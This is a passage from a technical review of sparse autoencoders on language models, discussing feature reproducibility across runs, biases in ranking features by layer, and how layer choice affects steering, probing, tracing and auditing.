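Separately trained SAEs can also agree less when they have more features than the data has true directions. In artificial data with 80 true directions, SAEs with 160 features recovered those directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but SAEs from different runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the spare features, because several features can fit the same true direction about equally well and different runs end up with different ones.

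Dead features lower the overall share of features that match, because there is no reason for them to match. If 40% of a dictionary is dead and 80% of the live features match, the share for the whole dictionary is at most about 48%. Dead or rarely active features may explain why studies disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Song and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for L1 SAEs, many of whose features were rarely active. But Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

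Random directions would essentially never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 by chance. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, and the best match for a direction among 16,384 random ones would be about 0.14. An average of best-match similarities should therefore be compared with 0.14 rather than zero.

Directions that many features have in common raise the level of chance. Suppose half the squared length of every decoder direction lies along one common direction. If r is the similarity of the remaining parts of two features, then

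cos(a, b) = 0.5 + 0.5r

and two unrelated features have a similarity of about 0.5. To pass the threshold, the remaining parts need a similarity of only 0.4. A layer with a strong common direction could therefore seem to have more reproducible features than it does. Something of the kind may affect real dictionaries. In Pythia-160M, pairs for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed still had an average similarity of 0.33, more than twice what random directions would give.

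A randomised copy of the language model provides a better baseline than random directions. Train several SAEs at the same layer of the copy, match them in the same way, and calculate

corrected agreement = (observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The match rate between dictionaries trained on a random network can serve as a baseline. If 60% of features match at each of two layers but the baselines are 5% and 40%, the corrected figures, (match − baseline) / (1 − baseline), are 58% and 33%. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2, and the stable share fell sharply in the random network even though its features could still have high detection scores. Comparing layers requires repeating the control at every layer, because features for particular tokens might reappear reliably near the input even in a random network.

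### Changing the training text

Changing the training text reduces agreement more than changing the seed does, at least in GPT-2 small. The evidence comes from 73 SAEs, most of them at layer 8. They had 3,072 to 12,288 features, with 16 to 64 active at a time in the TopK designs. The training texts were three large collections (OpenWebText, RedPajama and the Pile) and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. A feature counted as matched if its nearest counterpart had a similarity of at least 0.7.

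When only the random seed differed, 55 to 85% of decoder directions matched, and larger dictionaries agreed less. The share was 40 to 55% when the sparsity differed and 40 to 60% when the SAE design differed. Agreement was lowest between dictionaries trained on TinyStories and those trained on web text. If a layer's dictionary depends heavily on the training text, some of its features may reflect that text more than the language model.

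Encoder directions matched less often than decoder directions in every comparison, possibly because encoder directions also have to avoid responding to overlapping features. Studies that match only decoders may therefore overstate how often the matched features activate on the same inputs.

These comparisons across seeds and texts cover only layer 8. The only comparisons across depth are between neighbouring layers, using TopK SAEs trained on TinyStories at all 12 layers. Features matched much less often between early layers than between later ones. All 12 SAEs in each set started from the same seed, which may have made matches more common. Paulo and Belrose give the same warning about matches between layers of Gemma 2, because all the *Gemma Scope* SAEs share one seed.

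One hypothesis is that features match poorly between early layers because these layers contain many position features, which track where a token stands in the text and soon disappear. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and these vectors trace a helix with about two turns over 1,024 positions. The average activation of SAE features rises and falls twice over those positions in most layers, but four times in layers 1 to 3. Removing or shuffling the position vectors eliminates these waves.

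The early features also seem to form two groups, which might explain the doubling. If one group is active in the upper half of each wave and the other in the lower half, their average peaks twice per wave. But the groups might instead come from single-token features, which the token embeddings would produce near the input. It is unclear whether the pattern exists in models other than GPT-2 small, and the SAEs were trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

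Position features could also make early dictionaries less reproducible across seeds. A helix takes up only a few dimensions, so different runs might divide it into different directions, as with the plane in the artificial data. Removing the dimensions that encode position at layer 4 of GPT-2 and retraining SAEs from several seeds would test this. If the share of unstable features fell sharply from 21.9%, position features would be a major cause. But the typical unstable features at layer 7 respond to spelling, so position is unlikely to explain all of the instability.

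### Matching across language models

Two language models have different coordinates, so the cosine between a feature in one and a feature in the other has no meaning. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs features that are active on the same tokens, then tests whether the geometric relations among features in one model are similar to those among their partners in the other. For example, if the features for two emotions point in similar directions in one model, their partners should do so in the other.

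One study compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, for pairs such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. It reports that middle layers are highly similar, well above the level for randomly paired features. But it first dropped feature pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and feature pairs with no top token in common, which raised the scores. The result therefore applies to the features that correspond best, and is weak evidence of what share of a layer's dictionary reappears in another model.

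*Towards Universality* (2024) uses a measure closer to such a share. For each SAE feature in a 12-layer Pythia model, it finds the highest correlation, over a million tokens, with any feature in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Grouping these correlations by the Pythia feature's layer would show whether features in later layers have weaker matches in Mamba, though rare features would need a separate baseline.

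### Which prediction fits best

The data don't show that dictionaries generally fit worse in later layers. In GPT-2, separately trained dictionaries agree more in later layers than in early ones, and in the other language models agreement is roughly level or irregular through the middle layers. The last layer may be an exception, since overlap dropped there and SAEs in some Llama models also increase the loss most there.

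The view that early features are simple predicts high agreement in early layers, which fits the results even less well, although part of the reason may be that many simple features are rare. The near-constant overlap in the middle layers is closest to what we would expect if the tests were at fault, but that view doesn't explain why SAEs agree less in early layers. Agreement also doesn't prove that SAEs fit the model well, because two SAEs can make the same mistake, such as merging two model features that usually occur together.

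The missing experiment would measure agreement and interpretability on the same features at every layer, including the first and last. It would train SAEs with several seeds and on at least two training texts, keeping L0 and dictionary size equal. It would compare only live features that are active equally often. If low-scoring late-layer features reappeared across runs as reliably as high-scoring ones, their low scores would more likely come from poor descriptions or real complexity. If most of the low-scoring features appeared in only one run, the SAEs would probably be the cause, unless the features together spanned the same dimensions each time.

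## Why top-ranked features may come from early layers

Researchers with dictionaries for many layers sometimes rank all the features in one list and look only at the top. Early layers may supply most of the top features under one ranking and few under another, so a single list can't show which layers have the best features.

For example, among the 16 features that Heap and colleagues published from Pythia-6.9B, the five with the highest fuzzing scores all come from layers 0 to 12. Token entropy is higher when a feature spreads its activation over more tokens, and the five features with the highest token entropy all come from layers 16 to 28. Each range contains eight of the 16 features, so five features picked at random would all fall in a given range only about 1.3% of the time.

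The top of a ranking also exaggerates small differences between layers. Suppose the scores at two layers follow bell curves with an average of 0, but with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1. About 0.1% of features at the more varied layer score above 4, which is 33 times the 0.003% at the other. One layer can therefore supply most of the top-ranked features even though its typical feature is no better.

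### Reported cases of early concentration

In the clearest case, Zeng and colleagues compared four methods of choosing the most important layer for each token, from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These methods rank whole activations, not features. For three of the nine layers, the table shows how often each method chose that layer.

| Ranking | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
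| Effect of setting the whole activation to zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RouteSAE's learned router | 99.4% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Effect of removing only what the layer added | 17.5% | 3.6% | 15.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 15.4% | 8.9% | 17.8% |

Setting the activation at layer 3 to zero also removes the input to every later layer, so the measured effect includes the damage to those layers. Removing only what layer 3 added causes much less of this damage, and the top-ranked features are then no longer concentrated in the early layers.

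In other cases, the search is limited to early layers. *finding features causally upstream of refusal* looks for features that lead a chat model to refuse a request, using the gradient of a known "refusal direction" with respect to early-layer activations. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. The top features come from early layers by design, so the ranking can't show whether features in later layers matter more.

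Changing the criterion can also shift the top features from later layers to earlier ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and identified 540 as specific to one language. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, as were features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

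### Raw activation

Ranking features by raw activation favours layers with long activation vectors. Decoder directions usually have length one, so an SAE needs larger feature activations to reproduce a longer vector. In most of the models discussed so far, activation vectors get longer with depth, so this ranking favours late layers.

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* reports a pattern of this kind in GPT-2 small. The experiment used existing SAEs for layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 on 70 texts, including equations, Python code and web addresses. The strongest feature reached an activation of about 13 at layer 6 and about 37 at layer 11. The post describes the increase as a sign of sharper, more specialised features, but growth in the norm could produce it even if the features were no more specialised.

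The evidence is thin. The texts were synthetic, and the forum LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on language models. Still, the increase is in the direction expected from norm growth.

The post's measure of specialisation has the same problem, because it counts a feature as active on a text only if its activation exceeds 5. This threshold is 38% of the highest activation at layer 6 but 14% at layer 11, so late features can exceed it more easily. With the RouteSAE study's threshold of 15, no layer 6 feature would have counted as active on these texts.

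If early layers dominate a list ranked by raw activation, norm growth can't be the reason, because it would favor later layers. The norm could still be responsible in a model where it falls with depth. Otherwise, the first things to check are very large activations on a few tokens and features that track position.

### First tokens and position features

Very large activations, which often occur on the first token, can make features from early and middle layers rank above those from late layers. According to Delisle and Tan, early MLP blocks write these activations into a few dimensions of the residual stream. In Pythia-1.4B, they dominate the early and middle layers but not the last. A feature that helps reconstruct them can therefore activate very strongly at layer 3, while no feature at the last layer has a similar advantage.

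Such features can also dominate a ranking by importance, measured by how much zeroing a feature raises the model's loss. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way within single layers. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The cause was a small group of features that jointly reproduce the main direction of the activations. They made up about 1% of live features in each of the ten models, but their share of total importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary. Each feature also adds a component outside that direction, which the others in the group cancel. Removing one feature leaves the others' components partly uncancelled and makes the prediction worse, even if the removed feature has no clear meaning of its own.

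In Pythia-1.4B, the most important features were no longer unusually unreliable at the last layer. A list pooled over all its layers could therefore include many early and middle features because of this cancellation. Leaving features that partly align with the main direction out of the ranking corrects the problem without retraining the SAE. Reliability also depends on the SAE design. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 features had a match in other runs with TopK, while all of them did with an L1 penalty.

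A simple check is to leave out the first token and rank the features again. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that reproduce the main direction fire almost only on that token, which marks the beginning of the text, so leaving it out should remove most of them. This would not be enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have very large activations.

Position features could also favour early layers, at least in GPT-2 small, where they seem to be most common near the input. To find them, one can average each feature's activation at every position over many unrelated texts and calculate

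position share = variance of the position averages / total variance of the activation

A feature whose activation is always 4 at even positions and 0 at odd ones has a position share of 1. A feature for the word "panic" has a share near 0, because the word can appear anywhere. If most of the top-ranked features from early layers have high shares, position explains their rank better than content does. Repeating the calculation with positions counted from the start of each sentence would detect features that reset at each full stop.

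### Interpretability scores and activation frequency

Features that detect particular tokens tend to get high autointerpretability scores because they are easy to describe and test. Where such features are most common in early layers, as they seem to be in Pythia-6.9B, many of the top-ranked features will come from those layers.

But the bias towards token detectors doesn't always mean that the top-ranked features come mainly from early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the top features by detection or fuzzing score would include few from the earliest layers, and the top features by He and colleagues' scores would probably come more often from layers about a third of the way through the model.

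Tied scores can put early-layer features at the top of a ranking by accident. The test in SAEBench uses 14 passages per feature, so the score has only 15 possible values. If a tenth of the features in each layer's dictionary of 16,384 have perfect scores, more than 1,600 features per layer tie for first place. Many sorting programs keep tied entries in their original order, so if the features are listed by layer, all of the top 50 will come from layer 0. Shuffling the features before sorting avoids this.

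Ranking features by how often they activate can favour earlier layers. In the GPT-2 small experiment, the most frequent features were active on about 98% of the texts at layer 6 and about 87% at layer 11, so a ranking by frequency would favour layer 6. Ranking by peak activation would instead favour layer 11. Frequency doesn't always favour earlier layers, since dense features become more common at the very end of Gemma-2-2B.

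In any of these rankings, a feature that persists across layers can take several places. For example, the chain of panic features that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small could take six early-layer places in a top 50. Grouping such chains before ranking would prevent this, but researchers would then have to assign each chain to a layer. Always choosing the layer where a chain begins would bias the list towards early layers again.

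### Gradient times activation

Attribution methods rank features by their estimated influence on the model's output. For a feature with activation a and decoder direction d, a common score is

score = a × (g · d)

where g is the gradient of some objective, such as the log probability of the next token, with respect to the residual stream. The score estimates how much the objective would fall if the feature were inactive.

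The product of a feature's activation and its gradient is less sensitive to the activation norm than either factor alone. If a layer's activations were s times as long and later layers adjusted to keep the output the same, each feature activation would be s times as large and its gradient s times as small, so the product would not change. A ranking by gradient alone would therefore tend to favour layers with short activations, which are usually early ones.

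A feature with a small gradient can still rank near the top if its activation is large. In a vision model studied in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the feature ranked second by the product of activation and gradient was 146th by gradient alone. Its average activation was about 239.

At the last layer, the product has a built-in bias when applied to the whole activation. Let h be the activation just before the final normalisation and J(h) the objective.

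1. The final normalisation removes the length of its input, so h and λh give the same output for any positive λ. (Models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this very slightly inexact.)
2. The objective therefore stays the same: J(λh) = J(h).
3. By the chain rule, the derivative of J(λh) with respect to λ, taken at λ = 1, is g · h.
4. J(λh) doesn't change with λ, so this derivative is zero and g · h = 0.

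The activation h is also the sum of the features' contributions, the SAE's offset and its reconstruction error, so the scores of these parts must add up to zero at the last layer.

Individual features can still have high scores. For example, if h = (3, 4) and the objective is the first entry of h after h is scaled to length one, the objective is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096). A feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 scores +0.384, and one with direction (0, 1) and activation 4 scores −0.384, so both scores are large but they sum to zero.

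The total for the last layer is therefore zero, even though setting its activation to zero would destroy the prediction. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and shortening h slightly doesn't change the output. Shortening h at an earlier layer does change the output, because h then makes up a smaller share of the stream once later layers have added their outputs. Closer to the end, fewer layers remain to add anything, so the total tends to be closer to zero. Ranking layers by the size of g · h is therefore biased against the last layers.

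A pooled list of features need not have the same bias, because the cancellation affects only the sum of their scores. Ranking by absolute values avoids the cancellation. In the example, the two absolute scores add up to 0.768.

The total need not be zero if the score compares two prompts. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the difference between a feature's activation on the original prompt and on a corrupted one. If the corrupted prompt changes the activation in the example from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the total is

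g · [(3, 4) − (4, 3)] = −0.128 − 0.096 = −0.224

The actual difference in the objective is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so here the total is a good estimate.

Zeng and colleagues only considered candidates up to layer 11 of 16, so they left out the last layer. But their table shows how poorly the gradient can predict the effect of a large change. They derived g · h as an estimate of the effect of setting the whole activation to zero. Measured directly, that effect was largest at layer 3 for every token, but the estimate was largest there for only 15.4% of tokens.

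They prefer the estimate because zeroing a layer also disrupts everything after it. With the estimate, ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss, while SAEs trained on the layers selected by zeroing raised it by 0.107. This supports using the estimate to choose layers for training SAEs, but it doesn't show that those layers are the most important ones.

### Standardising the scores

Standardising scores makes them comparable across layers only if researchers standardise each layer separately. ScopeSAE instead standardises each token's scores across the layers, which can't change the order of the layers. If a token has scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at layers 3, 7 and 11, the standardised scores are 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, so layer 3 still ranks first.

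Standardizing scores can change which layer ranks first only if the mean and standard deviation come from each layer's own scores over many tokens. Suppose scores at layer 3 average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and scores at layer 11 average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A score of 0.6 at layer 3 then becomes 0.5, and a score of 0.1 at layer 11 becomes 3.0, so layer 11 ranks higher.

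This corrects for a layer whose scores are always high for some technical reason. But if layer 3 really has more influence on most tokens, the correction removes that difference too.

### Four features ranked in four ways

Researchers face similar choices when they rank features by activation. Suppose four features are active on a text. Two are at layer 2, where activations have a typical norm of 20, and two are at layer 10, where the typical norm is 80. The table gives each feature's activation on this text and the values after three corrections. The highest activation on any text is 10 for feature A, 5 for B, 60 for C and 20 for D.

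| Feature | Layer | Raw activation | Divided by layer norm | Divided by own maximum | Rank within layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2 |

The top two features by raw activation are C and D, both from layer 10. Dividing the activations by the layer norm puts A and C at the top, one from each layer. Dividing them instead by each feature's own maximum puts B and A at the top, both from layer 2. Ranking within layers gives a tie between A and C.

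Dividing by a layer's typical activation norm assumes that a feature matters in proportion to its share of the activation. This is reasonable where the next block receives only the direction of the residual stream. But the division discards absolute length, which matters for features that work by changing it, such as those that seem to control the model's confidence. The median is a better measure of the typical norm than the mean, which a few very large activations can distort.

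The correction can itself favour early layers if their activations have fewer parts. When an activation consists of s perpendicular parts of equal strength, the length of each part is 1/√s of the activation's length. This is 0.5 for four parts and 0.2 for 25. A feature that captures one part perfectly would score lower at a layer whose activations have more parts.

Something like this may have happened in ScopeSAE. Zeng and colleagues rescaled every activation separately, so norm growth can't explain differences between layers in their results. Their rule selected layers 3 to 5 for 37% of all tokens. But in a sample of 100 interpretable features, these layers supplied 55% of the strongest examples for word features, 75% for features that cover a concept across different words, and 76% for features that depend on context. Their share was below 37% only for features tied to punctuation, numbers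 and similar patterns, where it was 26%.

One possible reason is that a feature must exceed a fixed threshold of 15 to count as interpretable. After rescaling, every activation in this model has a length of √2048, or about 45, so the feature must contribute a vector about a third as long as the whole activation. If each activation were a sum of equal, perpendicular parts, a feature that captured one part could exceed the threshold only in activations with nine parts or fewer.

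The results for other models fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where 15 is half the length of the activation, 6% of the dictionary passed, compared with 46% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it is a quarter. The team attributes the larger number of features to richer structure in larger models, but the SAEs also differed in the number of active features. Counting the features at several thresholds would help separate these causes. If the early layers' share of the strongest examples fell towards 37% at lower thresholds, the threshold would be a likely reason for the concentration in early layers.

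Dividing each activation by the feature's own maximum treats every feature's highest activation as equivalent. This discards differences in strength between features and favours those with nearly constant activations. A feature that fires at about 5 whenever it detects a certain word will score close to 1 every time, whereas a feature with a wide range of activations usually scores much lower. If single-word detectors are more common in early layers, this correction will favour those layers.

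A feature's maximum also depends on a single token and tends to rise as researchers collect more text. A feature that has fired only once scores 1 on that token. The correction is useful only for ranking features on a particular text, because every feature reaches its maximum somewhere in the full collection, so ranked over all of it, they would tie at 1.

**Ranking within the layer** gives every layer the same number of places. It works with any score and isn't affected by the norm, but it doesn't account for which layers have better features. A top 52 from a model with 26 layers would contain two features from each, even if every feature in one layer were meaningless.

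## What the differences imply for choosing a layer

The best layer to use depends on the task, and it is not reliably the one whose features score highest for interpretability. For steering, the choice of layer may matter less than the choice of features within it.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's output by amplifying a feature while the model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts per layer from the written descriptions of *Gemma Scope* features and steered the model towards each concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2 have a harmonic mean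 of 0.5 and an ordinary average of 1.4.

Arad and colleagues ran this test on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, about halfway through the model, and layer 31, about three quarters through. They then kept only features whose output score reached a threshold.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
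| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Layer 31 is better than layer 20 without selection and at every selection threshold except the strictest, so the evidence favoring layer 20 is a single row of results. Few features at layer 20 probably pass the strictest threshold, since output scores in the middle layers are mostly low. Selection also leaves a different set of concepts at each layer, and some concepts may be easier to steer towards.

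Results from other methods suggest that layer 20 is a good place to steer with the right direction, even though the typical SAE feature there is a poor one. Wu and colleagues tested ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, and it scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. A simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, scored 0.322 and 0.158. Each layer had its own list of concepts, but the lists seem about equally hard, because asking for the concept in the prompt scored almost the same on both (1.075 and 1.072).

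Small differences between layers are weak evidence for choosing one over another. Wu and colleagues' scores for unselected SAE features were 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, whereas the first row of the table shows a higher score at layer 31. Arad and colleagues had to use a new sample of instructions because the original was not public, and they suggest that the judge model may also have contributed to the difference.

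In a second experiment, Arad and colleagues compared the effect of using later layers with the effect of selecting features by output score. They steered both Gemma 2 models on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and counted how many tokens in each continuation were on the feature's logit lens list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all layers and about 0.8 in the later layers alone. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, whether they started from all layers or only the later ones. Selecting features therefore helped more than moving to a later layer. However, the count favours this kind of selection because the output score uses the same list of tokens, a problem the *AxBench* ratings don't have.

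Better labels can also make a middle layer useful. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. They developed the method at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B and then tried it at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights. Prompting still worked better. Selecting features by output score improved the results only modestly, so an accurate feature label may provide much of the same benefit.

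### Does interpretability predict steering?

The layer with the higher input scores may not be the better layer for steering. In *SAEExplainer*, all five description methods had higher input scores at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B than at layer 20, but the best-selected SAE features and ReFT-r1 both steered better at layer 20. Two layers are too few to establish a pattern.

In the larger comparison, a 2025 study of 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found the weak correlation of about 0.30 mentioned earlier. Each SAE had 16,000 features, and the set covered three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820. The team scored interpretability with the SAEBench test and steering with the *AxBench* procedure, using 100 concepts per SAE.

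To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

The 95% interval for the result is 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 for the 15 SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at an L0 of 160, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. With so few SAEs, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero.

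Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, while selecting by output score reached 0.255. Interpretability did not predict which SAEs would gain most (a correlation of −0.07). This correlation doesn't establish their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features, because the gains are relative to each SAE's starting score. An SAE that improves from 0.20 to 0.30 gains only 50%, but it still steers better than one that gains 100% by improving from 0.10 to 0.20.

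All 90 SAEs came from one middle layer per model, so the study did not directly test differences between layers. But if interpretability is a weak guide within a layer, there is little reason to trust it more for comparing layers.

### Detecting a concept

Detection means deciding whether a text has some property, such as a grammatical error. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. An SAE probe uses the activations of selected SAE features instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The comparison used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary classifiers had done best there among the layers tested.

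In one study, the method that did best on validation data was chosen for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them also brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

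This comparison doesn't show whether SAE probes have a smaller disadvantage at other layers. They might do relatively well at a layer where ordinary probes are weak, but a researcher who can choose the layer would have little reason to work there. In the clinical model described earlier, the original activations also predicted deaths better than the SAE features from the same layer.

Probing results can depend as much on which tokens are used as on the probing method. Karvonen and colleagues combined each feature's activations over all tokens for the probing test in SAEBench, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token on 60 of the datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when an ordinary probe could also use every token.

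SAE features did better than logistic regression in one unusual case, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. About a quarter of the labels differed from the judgments of a panel of language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text matched the panel's judgments more often than logistic regression did, probably because the classifier was trained on the faulty labels, while the SAE was trained without any labels.

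For ordinary detection, the sensible procedure is to train a simple probe at several layers and choose the layer where the probe is most accurate on validation data. This doesn't require interpretability scores for the SAE features at those layers.

### Tracing a computation

Someone who wants to know how a model reaches an answer can't choose a layer by its scores, because the steps may be spread over many layers. Arad and colleagues suggest that middle-layer features with low input and output scores play intermediate roles. Such a feature may represent something that is neither in the text nor in the answer. To complete "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the", a model might first represent Kyoto, then Japan, then the yen. The Japan step would be essential, even though "Japan" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

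A small example shows what goes missing without such a step. Suppose a middle feature combines two early ones:

M = ReLU(A + B − 1)

and adds 3M to the logit of the answer. With A = B = 1, M is 1 and the answer gains 3. Removing either early feature sets M to zero and removes all 3 points. If M is left out of the account, A and B each seem to be worth 3 points, or 6 together, which is twice the real total. Including M explains the discrepancy, because the answer depends on both features being active at once.

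That is a reason to keep low-scoring features in the analysis, but it is not evidence that any particular one matters. The natural test is to remove a feature and measure the change, and Liu and Deng used it to show that many features without clear tokens affect attention. A feature whose removal has no effect may still have a role, because other features can substitute for it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes such a case in Qwen3-1.7B, involving three features associated with philosophy, wonder and disclaimers about being an AI. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength replaced much of the content with placeholders. The size of the disturbance doesn't seem to be the cause, because a strict test found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts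 with all three features suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 texts when random directions disturbed the activations equally. The three features had clear descriptions, so this isn't direct evidence about low-scoring features.

### The advice to use middle layers

Gulko and colleagues recommend the middle layers for practical work because layers 10 and 15 of Gemma-2-2B scored highest in *CE-Bench*. However, they tested only six layers of one model and did not test any practical use. For detection, their advice agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' result, since layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is also near the middle, but that result concerns ordinary probes, which don't depend on the quality of SAE features.

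For steering, middle layers are a reasonable place to start if the researcher can search for the right feature, but a worse one if the researcher has to choose features by their written descriptions. Features with high output scores become common only in the last third of Gemma-2-2B, so a feature picked at random from layer 10 or 15 would probably steer badly. *CE-Bench* can still rank these layers highly because its score depends on a few exceptional features.

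### Auditing a model

An audit might search a model for a concept it should not have, such as knowledge of a dangerous procedure. If the auditor finds no matching feature in one layer's dictionary, the model may still have the concept, because the feature may be clearer at another layer or the SAE may not have learned it. Jørgensen and Hansen note that SAE features are not guaranteed to be a complete list, and separately trained dictionaries do contain different features.

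Kantamneni and colleagues give examples of three other ways to miss a concept:

- The description can be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search for "Italy" would not have found it.
- The feature can be too narrow. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.
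- The concept can be spread over several features. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that recognising politicians among historical figures took all eight of the features they had selected.

A failed search is some evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose an auditor thinks the model is equally likely to have the concept or lack it, and that searching one layer finds the concept 60% of the time if the model has it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the concept falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Five failed searches would reduce it to about 1% if they were independent, but searches of five layers are not. A concept that is rare in the SAEs' training text may be missing from all five dictionaries, in which case the later searches add very little evidence.

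A better check is to collect examples of the concept and train ordinary probes at several depths. If a probe succeeds where the SAE search failed, the activations contain the information and the problem lies in the dictionary or its descriptions. Successful results also need checking, since they can reflect a quirk of the dataset. In one dataset, a feature that fires mainly on punctuation separated human text from AI text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

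### What to report

Anyone who publishes results for SAE features at some layer should give readers enough to compare them with results from another:

- The layer, as a number and as a share of the model's depth, and whether the numbering starts at zero. "Layer 20" is halfway through Gemma-2-9B but near the end of Gemma-2-2B.
- L0, along with the dictionary size. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better with more active features, while Jørgensen and Hansen saw little effect of L0 on steering, so a value that suits one use may not suit the other.
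- How the activations were normalised, and their typical norm at that layer. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average norm was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector of length 35 is therefore as long as the whole activation in one model and about 2% as long in the other. The choice of tokens matters as well, since the norm in Qwen3-1.7B was only about 840 on the text that the model wrote itself.
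- A baseline at the same layer. For detection, this can be logistic regression on the original activations. For steering, it should include a direction learned from labelled examples and random directions that disturb the activations equally. Random directions are not harmless, since in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments they reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.
- Results at more than one depth, and preferably at three or more, because two layers can't distinguish a steady trend from a peak or a dip. The same features should be scored for interpretability and tested in the intended use at each depth.
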